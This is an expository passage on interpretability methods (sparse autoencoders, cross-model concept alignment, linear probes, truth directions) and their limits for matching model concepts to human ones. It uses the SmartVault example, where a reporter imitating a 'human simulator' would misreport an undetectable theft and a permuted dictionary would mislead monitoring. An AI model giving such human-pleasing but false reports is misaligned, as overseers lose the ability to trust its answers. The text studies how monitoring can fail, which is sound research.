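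Specific disagreements are probably the most useful output. Researchers learned something definite about one classifier from the lizards among the plants. Researchers studying the water-supply model could look for similar disagreements by leaving out the late invoices and using only incidents near the edge of "harm": a real chlorine leak, a leak drill, a false alarm, and a burst main in an empty street. If people group the drill with the false alarm but the model's unfitted activations place it next to the real leak, the researchers know what to investigate next.

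## Matching model concepts to human concepts one by one

Suppose the water-supply model's activations do place the leak drill next to the real leak. To find out why, the researchers need to know which features the two incidents share, and whether people would recognise any of those features as a concept. They can't learn this from a similarity score, because rotating the activations leaves the score unchanged. Testing claim B, that a particular model concept corresponds to a particular human one, requires a list of the model's concepts to compare with ours.

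### Splitting activations into candidate concepts

Single neurons make a poor list, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a direction in the space of activations. For activations a, the autoencoder computes a strength for every entry and then tries to rebuild a from the dictionary D:

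s = ReLU(Wa + b), â = sD

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts W, b and D to make the following quantity small:

‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in s)

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second pushes most strengths to zero, so that each input activates only a few entries. A popular alternative, TopK, keeps only the k largest strengths. Take a layer with two units and a dictionary with three entries: "leak" (1, 0), "drill" (0, 1) and "hospital" (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) could be 1.2 of "leak" plus 1.6 of "drill", or just 2 of "hospital". Both rebuild the activations exactly, but the strengths add up to 2.8 for "leak" plus "drill" and only 2 for "hospital", so training favours "hospital". Researchers name an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

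However, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right entries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of those features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real activations, they compared trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had fixed at random values. The random versions scored nearly as well as the trained ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and about as well for editing a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). A human name that seems to fit an entry is therefore weak evidence that the entry is a real unit of the model's processing.

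The dictionary also depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only those weights. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries each shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to break up the activations rather than as a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

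*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited data, would produce approximately the same dictionary and strengths, apart from the order and sign of the entries. Anyone can test for this by training twice with different seeds. A researcher who thinks that entry 4,012 is "harm" should at least check that a similar entry appears in both runs. But both runs could produce the same wrong features, because the definition doesn't require features to match the real causes of the data.

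### What it means for two dictionaries to match

Now suppose there are two networks, i and j, each with its own autoencoder. The same picture produces activations xᵢ in one network and xⱼ in the other. Write E for the encoder, which turns activations into concept strengths, and D for the decoder, which turns strengths back into activations. In June 2026, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, pointed out that researchers had been using "concept alignment" for several different properties:

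| | For each input | Only in distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Dⱼ(Eᵢ(xᵢ)) = xⱼ | Over all inputs, Dⱼ(Eᵢ(xᵢ)) is distributed like xⱼ |
| Concept consistency | Eᵢ(xᵢ) = Eⱼ(xⱼ) | Over all inputs, Eᵢ(xᵢ) is distributed like Eⱼ(xⱼ) |

Translation means that the two dictionaries can be used to turn one network's activations into the other's. This is narrower than the translation map in the SmartVault, which leads to human concepts. Concept consistency means that the concepts match, so that entry 12, for example, is as active in one network as in the other. A match in distribution is much weaker than a match for each input. If half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, a map that turns every dog into a cat and every cat into a dog can match the distribution while getting every picture wrong.

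In theory, concept consistency implies translation. If Eᵢ(xᵢ) = Eⱼ(xⱼ), applying Dⱼ to both sides gives Dⱼ(Eᵢ(xᵢ)) = xⱼ, provided that the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly. Translation implies concept consistency only if Dⱼ never turns two different sets of strengths into the same activations, which isn't guaranteed when the dictionary has more entries than the layer has units. For example, if entries 7 and 12 both point in the "dog" direction, one encoder could use entry 7 for dogs and the other entry 12. Translation would work perfectly even though the two encoders activate different entries for dogs.

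Dhimoila and colleagues tested these relationships on three vision models, with dictionaries eight times as large as the layers they described. Their consistency score measures whether concepts carry over from one network to the other. For example, they trained a classifier on a few of one network's entries and applied it to the same-numbered entries of the other. They also deleted the entries for certain classes and checked whether the other network lost those classes and kept the rest. The translation score is based on similar tests of the dictionary directions and on how well the translated activations match the real ones.

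| Training goal, besides reconstruction | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation, all pictures paired | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Consistency, all pictures paired | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both, all pictures paired | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Both, no pictures paired | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Both, 1% paired | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Both, 0.1% paired | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Training for either property did not reliably produce the other. The proof assumes perfect reconstruction and exact agreement, which real training doesn't achieve. Matching without any pairs did no better than not trying, because many maps produce the same overall distribution and the data don't identify the right one. Checking that activations could be recovered after translation to the other network and back didn't help either. An autoencoder trained this way scored 0.07 for translation and zero for consistency. This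 is a reason for caution about methods like de Blanc's, which also judged a pair of maps by translating there and back.

The distribution-matching goals became useful once 1 per cent of the training set (about 12,000 pictures) was paired to serve as anchors. The result was at least as good as with every picture paired.

Comparisons of published scores also need to account for how each method computes its concepts. A crosscoder, a popular design, adds the outputs of both encoders into one shared set of concept strengths. It scored 0.79 for consistency when it had access to both networks at once and zero when each encoder was used alone.

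Aligning two dictionaries could force a match where none exists. To test this, Dhimoila and colleagues built pairs of artificial systems with 32 underlying factors each. When the two systems shared eight factors, autoencoders trained separately recovered all the factors unique to each system but put only 2.5% of the shared ones in the same slot. Training for translation on paired data raised this to 97.5%, and the autoencoders still recovered 98.8% of the unique factors. When the systems had no factors in common, paired training produced no false shared concepts in any of five runs. This result is reassuring, though the systems were linear and simple.

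The researchers also checked their score against human judgement. Eight volunteers, recruited from colleagues and relatives, saw the pictures that most activated one entry in one network. They then chose whether the pictures for the corresponding entry in a second network or those for a random entry were more similar. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants picked the corresponding entry 66.5% of the time when the benchmark rated the match as good, 58.6% when it rated the match as bad, and 51.7% when the dictionaries had not been trained to match. After adjusting for differences between participants and between entries, the odds of a correct choice were 1.50 times as high for good matches as for bad ones, and 2.75 times as high as for the unaligned dictionaries. The benchmark therefore tracks something people can see, although participants still failed to recognise a third of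 the matches it rated as good.

### What changes when one side is a person

All of this work compares models with models, or the image and text sides of one model. The volunteers judged whether two sets of pictures looked alike, and no study compared an entry with a volunteer's own concept.

Replacing network j with a person removes most of what the method relies on. Researchers have no complete record of the person's internal state (xⱼ) and no dictionary for reconstructing it, only the person's words and choices. Translation in Dhimoila's sense therefore has no target, and concept consistency only measures whether an entry in the model's dictionary is active when a person would use a certain word.

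The pairs also change, which matters more for ontology identification. Two networks can both process any picture, so the researchers could draw their 1% at random from the whole dataset. When one side is a person, a pair is an input plus a correct human label, and people can supply those only for cases they can check. Twelve thousand labelled nights at the SmartVault would include no undetectable thefts. The 1% result is encouraging evidence that a match might need few labels, but it depends on the labels covering the same kinds of cases as the rest of the data.

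### Comparing a model with a human hierarchy

*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a hierarchy of concepts that people have already written down, such as one in which maples and oaks are trees, and tests whether a model's confusions fit it. If a model has learned the concept "tree", it should confuse maples with oaks more often than with motorcycles.

The method adds up the model's probabilities as it climbs the hierarchy. It then measures how much of the model's uncertainty disappears at the higher level, using entropy, H = −Σ v log v, where the v's are the probabilities at one level. Suppose a classifier gives 60%, 20% and 20% to its three favourite answers for each of three pictures. The entropy is 0.95 every time, but the pictures can differ a great deal one level up:

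| Model's three answers (60%, 20%, 20%) | Entropy one level up | Uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Maple, oak, willow (all trees) | 0 | 100% |
| Shark (a fish), whale, dolphin (aquatic mammals) | 0.67 | 29% |
| Elephant, mushroom, lamp (nothing in common) | 0.95 | 0% |

Boggust and colleagues applied this to a small image classifier with 100 classes and an accuracy of 67.7%. On pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, the parent concept "people" resolved 74% of the uncertainty, which is good evidence that the model groups people together. Alignment was weaker in the model's mistakes. The model was confident of one class or one broader category in nearly half of its decisions, but those decisions accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. In about half of its mistakes, it spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts.

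A low score can also result from flaws in the hierarchy. The dataset's creators gave every category exactly five members, so they had to split vehicles into two arbitrary groups, and unsurprisingly the model hadn't learned the split. The shark is a subtler case, because it belongs with the whale by appearance but with the goldfish by biology, and a model trained on tiny pictures has little chance of learning biology.

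The main limitation for claim B is that the method uses only the model's outputs. It can show that a model behaves as if it had a concept of "tree", but it cannot locate that concept in the activations. It also provides little evidence about cases where the model is confident and correct, because there is no confusion to analyse.

### Detecting a concept missing from the human list

A hierarchy contains only concepts that people have thought of. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for signs that a set of concepts is incomplete. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the Earth's surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. But a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both. The usual relation between the two distances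 no longer holds, and explaining why requires a third concept, depth, which the traveller doesn't have.

In a network, the known concepts are directions that researchers have trained to match human labels, and the candidates for unknown ones are the entries of a sparse autoencoder. Let z be the similarity between two known concepts, and s₁ and s₂ their similarities to some entry. The three are "frustrated" if

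sign(z) ≠ sign(s₁ × s₂)

For the poles, z is negative, but s₁ × s₂ is positive because depth is negatively related to both distances. Parisini and colleagues use a similarity measure that gives more weight to directions that affect the model's predictions in borderline cases. This measure could distinguish a simulated round Earth from a flat one (p = 0.005), which ordinary geometric similarity could not do.

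They also tried two real tasks. One was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and sentiment intensity as the missing one. The other was telling gulls from terns in photographs. In both, frustration fell when they added the missing concept to the list, though only just significantly (p = 0.049). The researchers picked the missing concept in advance because they knew it would clash, so they have not yet shown that the test can discover a concept nobody had in mind.

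The SmartVault suits this test. "The camera shows the diamond" and "the diamond is in the room" normally go together, but tampering makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Tampering should therefore show up as a frustrating concept, and the clash would suggest that the list of known concepts is incomplete. This depends on correct labels. If people have labelled the thefts as "diamond in the room", both known concepts will have the same relationship with tampering, and the clash disappears. The test will also miss an absent concept that is unrelated to the known ones or that fits their usual relationship, so finding no clash is poor evidence that the list is complete.

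### Whose concept is the target?

So far "the human concept" has been in the singular. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, measured how much people differ. They asked 125 people to define nine everyday concepts in 100–150 characters each, and used a language model to turn each definition into a vector. The dissimilarity between two people's definitions is

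δ = (1 − cosine similarity) ÷ 2

For each concept they then fitted the model

δᵢⱼ = α + aᵢ + aⱼ + ε

where α is the average dissimilarity and aᵢ shows how far person i tends to be from everyone else. "Sharedness" is 1 − α. "Idiosyncrasy" is the share of the variation in δ that comes from the personal terms, 2τ² ÷ (2τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of the a's and σ² that of ε.

Sharedness ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket". Definitions of "rose" and "jacket", which have little to do with each other, would score 0.665, so these scores indicate less agreement than they seem to. On average, two people's definitions of "plant" were slightly less alike than definitions of "rose" and "flower". The researchers had reason to expect natural kinds to be more widely shared than artefacts or social concepts, but found that they were not.

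Idiosyncrasy was between 65% and 73%, which means that the differences between pairs of people mostly come from some individuals being far from everybody. An unusual writing style could have the same effect, and the figure is not the share of what people mean that is private. Another result suggests that the personal part is modest. Predicting which of two examples someone would find more typical worked 63.0% of the time using their own definition and 60.6% of the time using another participant's.

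None of the nine concepts was as contested as "harm", for which differences between people's concepts would matter much more. The people who label incidents for the water-supply model may disagree about whether a false alarm that frightens a neighbourhood counts as harm. A feature that matches the average of their answers may not match any one labeller's concept. It would be more informative to report the model's agreement with each labeller next to the labellers' agreement with each other.

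Written standards don't settle which human concepts a model should match. When Boggust and colleagues showed medical coders a hospital dataset, the coders found that its records used vague "unspecified" codes far more often than good practice allows. The official disease hierarchy, the hospital's habits and an individual doctor's judgement are different targets for a model to match. Boggust and colleagues also warn that formal hierarchies favour knowledge that is easy to formalise.

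### How a dictionary can fit too easily

Even when people agree on the human concept to be matched, a good fit may be easy to achieve. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since the two always occur together. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but he would first have to translate "same", and he can keep either reading by adjusting that translation.

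Hilary Putnam made the point with simple logic. If we shuffle the objects that words refer to and reinterpret the other words to compensate, every sentence keeps its truth value. "Cat" might then apply to cherries, as PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* explains. Putnam thought this result counted against metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world has a definite structure independent of how anyone describes it, because he found it absurd that reference could be so indeterminate. Haukioja (2017) lists Putnam's argument, Quine's, and Saul Kripke's puzzle about what it is to follow a rule as three central arguments about indeterminate reference in analytic philosophy.

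In a small version for the vault, the predictor tracks whether each of three items is inside the room. Item 1 is the diamond, item 2 is a painting and item 3 is a statue.

| Phrase | Intended dictionary | Permuted dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | item 1 | item 2 |
| "the painting" | item 2 | item 3 |
| "the statue" | item 3 | item 1 |
| "x is in the room" | x is inside | the item before x is inside (item 3 comes before item 1) |

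To determine whether the diamond is in the room, the permuted dictionary looks up item 2 (the painting), goes back one, and checks whether item 1 (the diamond) is there. It gives the right answer every night, including the night of the undetectable theft, so no set of questions like this one could expose the permutation. This is harmless for someone who only wants answers. But a researcher who used the dictionary to find the model's concept of the diamond, in order to monitor or change it, would get its concept of the painting instead.

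The damaging version preserves only the answers that the teacher gives. In its dictionary, "the diamond" refers to item 1 whenever a person watching the footage would reach the right conclusion, and to some item still in the room whenever they wouldn't. (Putnam's own example is similarly contrived, with a word that refers to cherries in some situations and cats in others.) After an undetectable theft, "the diamond" refers to the painting, so a reporter using this dictionary would give the same answers as the human simulator. Yet the reporter would in a sense be honest, since each answer is true of the predictor's variables under its dictionary. A guarantee of truthful translation is therefore not enough, because the reporter must also use the intended dictionary, and the teacher's answers don't determine which one that is.

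Logicians have known for a century that such interpretations are easy to find. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, and the standard proof shows how to construct one. *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (Khlentzos, 2025) gives a small example. In a theory about three sprinters, b and p have a certain property and g doesn't. The theory is true if b, g and p are the numbers 3, 4 and 5 and the property is being odd. A large network provides far more material for such interpretations than three numbers do. Mistakes in the teacher's answers favour a scrambled dictionary, just as they favour the human simulator.

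### Four replies

More labelled data quickly reduces the number of accidental matches. Suppose each of 131,000 entries were on or off at random in every case. With ten labelled cases, about 128 entries would match all the labels by chance. With 30 cases, the chance of even one such match is about one in 8,000. Real entries are not random, and a reporter that can combine entries has many more chances to find an accidental match, but more labelled cases still make such matches rarer. However, extra checkable cases cannot rule out a dictionary that agrees with the intended one on every checkable case.

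Simplicity should help with that, because the contrived definition of "the diamond" is much longer than "item 1". *Putnam's Paradox* (van Fraassen, 1997) describes a related reply to Putnam from David Lewis, who held that some classes of things are natural and others arbitrary, so an interpretation that relies on arbitrary classes is worse. Putnam answered such proposals by saying that they just add one more sentence to the theory, which he could reinterpret like the rest. This answer is less persuasive for a neural network, because researchers can restrict the allowed dictionaries directly and don't need any sentence to be true.

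It is hard to decide which concepts count as natural. One option is to treat each sparse autoencoder entry as a natural concept, but most of Paulo and Belrose's entries changed with the random seed. A wrong dictionary from human concepts to model concepts can also be short. If the predictor already has a variable for what a viewer would conclude, the dictionary can match "the diamond is in the room" to that variable, so a penalty on complicated reporters may not exclude human simulators.

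A more promising approach is to examine the predictor's internal structure instead of only relabelling its parts. The permuted dictionary labels item 2 as the diamond, so a researcher could change item 2 and see whether the predicted footage shows a missing diamond or a missing painting. Structure alone may not always show what is being represented, since an unlabelled diagram of the solar system could also be read as an old-fashioned diagram of an atom. Such exact coincidences are rare in practice, but loose tests are common. A sufficiently flexible map can pass a causal test, and Korznikov's random dictionaries did as well as trained ones at editing behaviour.

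The last reply relies on a concept's history. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave that name to the planet Galle had found, and others picked it up from them. Researchers could similarly watch a concept form during training, name it while the model is still simple enough to understand, and follow it from one checkpoint to the next. The framework of Dhimoila and colleagues covers this case, because two checkpoints of one model can count as the two systems being compared. Pairs are then easy to collect, and people needn't be able to check them, since both checkpoints can process footage of an undetectable theft without anyone labeling it.

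When a feature appeared in training might also help show whether it represents what happened or what people would say happened. A feature that appeared while the model was learning only from sensor readings, before it had seen any human descriptions, is less likely to represent a reviewer's opinion. But concepts can split or change as training continues, and matching features across checkpoints only carries the original name forward. If the researchers misread the feature when they named it, the matching will repeat their mistake at every later checkpoint.

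## Probing a model for a single concept

Researchers who care about only one human concept don't need a full dictionary of the model's concepts. They can choose the concept first and train a probe to read it from the model's activations. Probes take little compute to train and often score above 95%. But claim C is about reading a concept from the activations beyond what can be read from the input alone, and a probe can score high for less interesting reasons.

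### How to train a probe

Suppose the water-supply researchers want to know whether their model's activations contain information about contamination. They would:

1. collect a thousand or so incident reports and label each one "contaminated" or "not contaminated";
2. run the model on each report and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last word, since most language models process text from left to right and have the whole report available only there;
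3. train the probe on about 70% of the reports;
4. test it on the other 30%;
5. compare the score with controls, which show how well a probe can do for uninteresting reasons.

The usual choice is a linear probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard form:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−w·(h − μ)))

Here h is the list of activations, μ is its average over the training set, and w is a list of weights learned in training. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far each input's activations lie along it. For example, if there are two units, with w = (2, −1) and h − μ = (0.5, −1), the dot product is 2 and p is 88%.

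Many studies report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher p than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe's score depends on the probe and the labelled data as well as on the model, as Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method. With enough capacity and examples, a probe can learn the task by itself and use the activations only to identify the input.

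Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "the" might always be labelled 10 and "ran" 37. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

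Selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe has the highest accuracy on the real task, but it is nearly as accurate when the labels are random. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Words are easier to identify from the first layer, which may explain its extra accuracy.

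This control has weaknesses, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still recommends it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that pure memorisation is the best possible strategy on a control task, which makes the task unlike anything in real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a network with random weights, so the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. Belinkov adds that it isn't clear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences, such as truth or harm.

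For those properties, researchers can use the network with random weights as the control. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, did this with true and false statements about animals. Four kinds of probe had AUROCs of 1.0 on the trained language model Llama-3.1-8B, but between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy with random weights. So the probes couldn't construct the distinction from arbitrary features of the text.

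### What the input already gives away

A probe may do better on a trained network than on a random one only because the trained network preserves clues in the wording that the random one scrambles. If every contaminated incident in the dataset mentions a smell, a probe can score well by detecting the word "smell". Probes for malicious requests may do something similar. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), one that was 99.6% accurate on its own dataset fell to 29.5% on another.

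Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best possible score from a stated set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom.

Share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

For numerical targets, each score is an R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. The floor is 1 − E[Var(T | O)] ÷ Var(T), where T is the target and O is the simple inputs. The ceiling uses the same formula with the full input in place of O.

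Garg tested the method on small networks that combine the results of several studies, as a medical meta-analysis does. Each study i reports an estimated effect and the variance of its sampling error, σᵢ². The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance τ² that is not given to the network. To weight the studies correctly, the network has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter. The probe's target is log Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), the log of the studies' total precision. Garg used only the sampling variances for the floor, and both the variances and the estimates for the ceiling.

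| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Share recovered | 0.63 ÷ 0.81 = 78% | 0.31 ÷ 0.38 = 82% |

In the shifted data, sampling error was much larger than the real differences between studies, so the data contained less information about τ². The probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 and the network's prediction error rose twelvefold. These changes don't show that the network's representation had broken down, because it still recovered about four-fifths of what could be recovered.

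Very different raw scores can also reflect similar success. In two datasets of gene activity in single cells, probes on a biological model scored 0.81 and 0.57. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and the ceiling was 0.97 in both, so the probes covered 57% and 52% of the range from floor to ceiling.

When the SmartVault's footage shows whether the diamond has gone, the floor is close to 1 and leaves little headroom. A high probe score therefore means least in the ordinary cases that researchers can check. A probe could demonstrate more on nights when the footage is misleading, but researchers would then need labels from another source. If the rest of the predictor's input doesn't reveal the theft either, the ceiling is no higher than the floor and no probe could detect the theft.

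### An audit of four well-known claims

Garg then re-examined four published claims about language models and similar networks:

- Llama-2 represents where places are.
- A network trained on the board game Othello represents the board.
- Language models represent whether a statement is true.
- A chatbot represents its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

The floor for places, truth and users came from classifiers that saw only short runs of letters or words. The floor for Othello came from a record of which player placed the disc on each square, ignoring the captures that change a disc's colour. Scores are R² for places and accuracy for everything else.

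| Claim | Floor | Linear probe | Headroom recovered | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 | 70–77% | Yes |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 | 4% at best | Not shown |
| Othello board as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | None | Not shown |
| Othello board as mine, yours or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% | Yes |
| Truth, tested on a new kind of statement | 0.49–0.50 | 0.96–0.99 | 92–98% | Yes, for these tests |
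| User demographics | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | Too little to measure | Not shown |

The spelling of a place's name alone explains 61% of the variation in location worldwide, but the probes do much better. In New York, where names often contain a borough or a street number, the probes do no better than spelling.

The truth result depends on testing a probe on statements unlike those it learned from. In datasets of number comparisons ("Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven"), the wording alone predicts the labels with 97–99% accuracy, so a probe's high score there is little evidence that it detects truth. When tested on Spanish–English translations, a wording classifier trained on the comparisons does no better than guessing, while probes trained on the same comparisons reach 97%.

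The evidence is weakest for the demographic claim. AI systems wrote the conversations while playing users with a given age or education, and they made the attribute obvious. When Garg trained the wording classifier on one system's conversations and tested it on another's, its accuracy fell to 76–90%, so some of the clues came from the style of the system playing the user. As Garg notes, this doesn't show that the chatbot lacks a representation of its user. To test whether it has one, researchers would need conversations that reveal the attribute less openly.

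These percentages are approximate. A better text classifier would raise the floor and lower the share recovered. For everything except Othello, Garg also had to set the ceiling at 1, so the true share may be larger. When the floor and the probe's score are both close to 1, comparing them directly is better, because a difference of one percentage point can greatly change the share.

### The wrong question about Othello

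The two Othello rows describe the same network and the same boards. In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs. When a player encloses a line of the opponent's discs, those discs flip to the player's colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The network was given neither the board nor the rules, yet the move it ranked highest was legal 99.99% of the time.

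To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27–29% on a network with random weights. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form. Nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time.

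In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of by colour. This raised the best linear probe's accuracy from 75.0% to 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which reports almost the same score, explains that these labels suit the task because a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player making it, not on what colour they are.

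To see why the original question failed, let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is.

| Player to move | Disc | m | t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Black | Yours | −1 | +1 | White |
| White | Mine | +1 | −1 | White |
| White | Yours | −1 | −1 | Black |

The colour is the product m × t, where +1 means black. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, am + bt + c. The sum is positive for both black rows only if a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. It is negative for both white rows only if −a + b + c < 0 and a − b + c < 0, and adding these gives c < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions, but a nonlinear probe can compute the product.

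This is a small ontology mismatch. People describe the board in colours, the network represents it relative to the player, and one multiplication translates between the two. The information was in the activations, but researchers who stopped at the linear probe might have concluded that the network had no model of the board. Belinkov quotes several papers that draw this kind of conclusion from low scores. A failed probe can mean that the model lacks the information, but it can also mean that the researchers probed for a human concept that doesn't match how the model represents it.

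A linear probe for "harmful" might likewise fail on water-supply plans because the model represents whether a plan is worse than current practice rather than whether it is harmful. A plan that leaves some lead in the water would then register as better than current practice in a city with old lead pipes and worse in a city with new, lead-free pipes. One could still recover harm, but only by combining that feature with another for how bad current practice is.

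When a linear probe fails, researchers can switch to a more powerful one, but that probe may compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the network. Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white reached 89% accuracy but recovered only 45% of the headroom above a baseline that ignores captures. Nanda and colleagues had better evidence that the network itself represents discs as "mine" and "yours". When they added the probe's direction to the activations to flip a disc, the network's predicted moves mostly fitted the altered board, averaging 0.10 errors compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

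Nanda and colleagues unexpectedly found that the network represents which discs have just flipped, as well as the board. Late in the game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board can be read. But the basic result seems robust, because Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the board layout in seven language models of different designs.

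Othello is also an unusually easy case because the researchers knew the complete state of the game and could list every reasonable way to describe a disc, which nobody has done for harm.

### Is there one direction for truth?

If a language model had a single direction for truth, the SmartVault's owner might not have to find the model's concept of a diamond. The owner could give the model the sentence "The diamond is in the room" and read from the activations whether it was true. The same probe would work for any other sentence, such as "The water is safe". This depends on the model representing truth in the same way across subjects.

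In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found that the direction a linear probe learns for correctness often differs between tasks. They trained probes to detect whether a model's own answers were correct, using seven sets of questions that ranged from trivia to biology and school mathematics. For most pairs of tasks, the cosine between the two probes' directions was below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Probes transferred between similar trivia datasets but did badly elsewhere. Even the best combination of the six other directions did worse than a probe trained on the target task. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also reports nearly orthogonal directions for different skills.

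However, a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, which is far from orthogonal. In the main model's 3,584 dimensions, random directions would nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.3 would indicate that two directions have something in common.

Cosines can also mislead because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Take two probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their cosine is −0.98, so they look like opposites. But if the first activation has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.0001, the probes give almost identical scores. Weighting the calculation by variance gives a cosine of +0.98. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that this weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well truth probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

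Bao and colleagues had more encouraging results. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions. The probes failed for all six topics on Llama-2-7B, but worked for four on Llama-3.1-8B, five on Llama-3.1-70B, and all six on its instruction-tuned version. Success only required an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on exam questions and trivia. When they kept only the answers that a probe classified as true, accuracy on trivia rose from 55% to 64%.

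The two results are less contradictory than they look. Azizian and colleagues tested whether a model's own answers were right, mostly across very different tasks. Bao and colleagues used larger models and started with short statements that the model only had to read.

### Probes that invert on "not"

In April 2026, Poulis and colleagues showed that the answer also depends on which layer one probes. They trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on statements containing "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they consistently rated false statements as true and true ones as false.

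A natural explanation is that the early layers represent whether the city and country belong together:

| Statement | True? | Do the city and country belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |

The last two columns are identical on plain statements and opposite on negated ones, so plain statements alone can't show which one the probe learned. The measurements fit this explanation. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, while a general direction that ignores negation explained about 10%. The two explained equal shares at layer 12. By the middle layers the general direction was dominant, and the probes handled "not" correctly.

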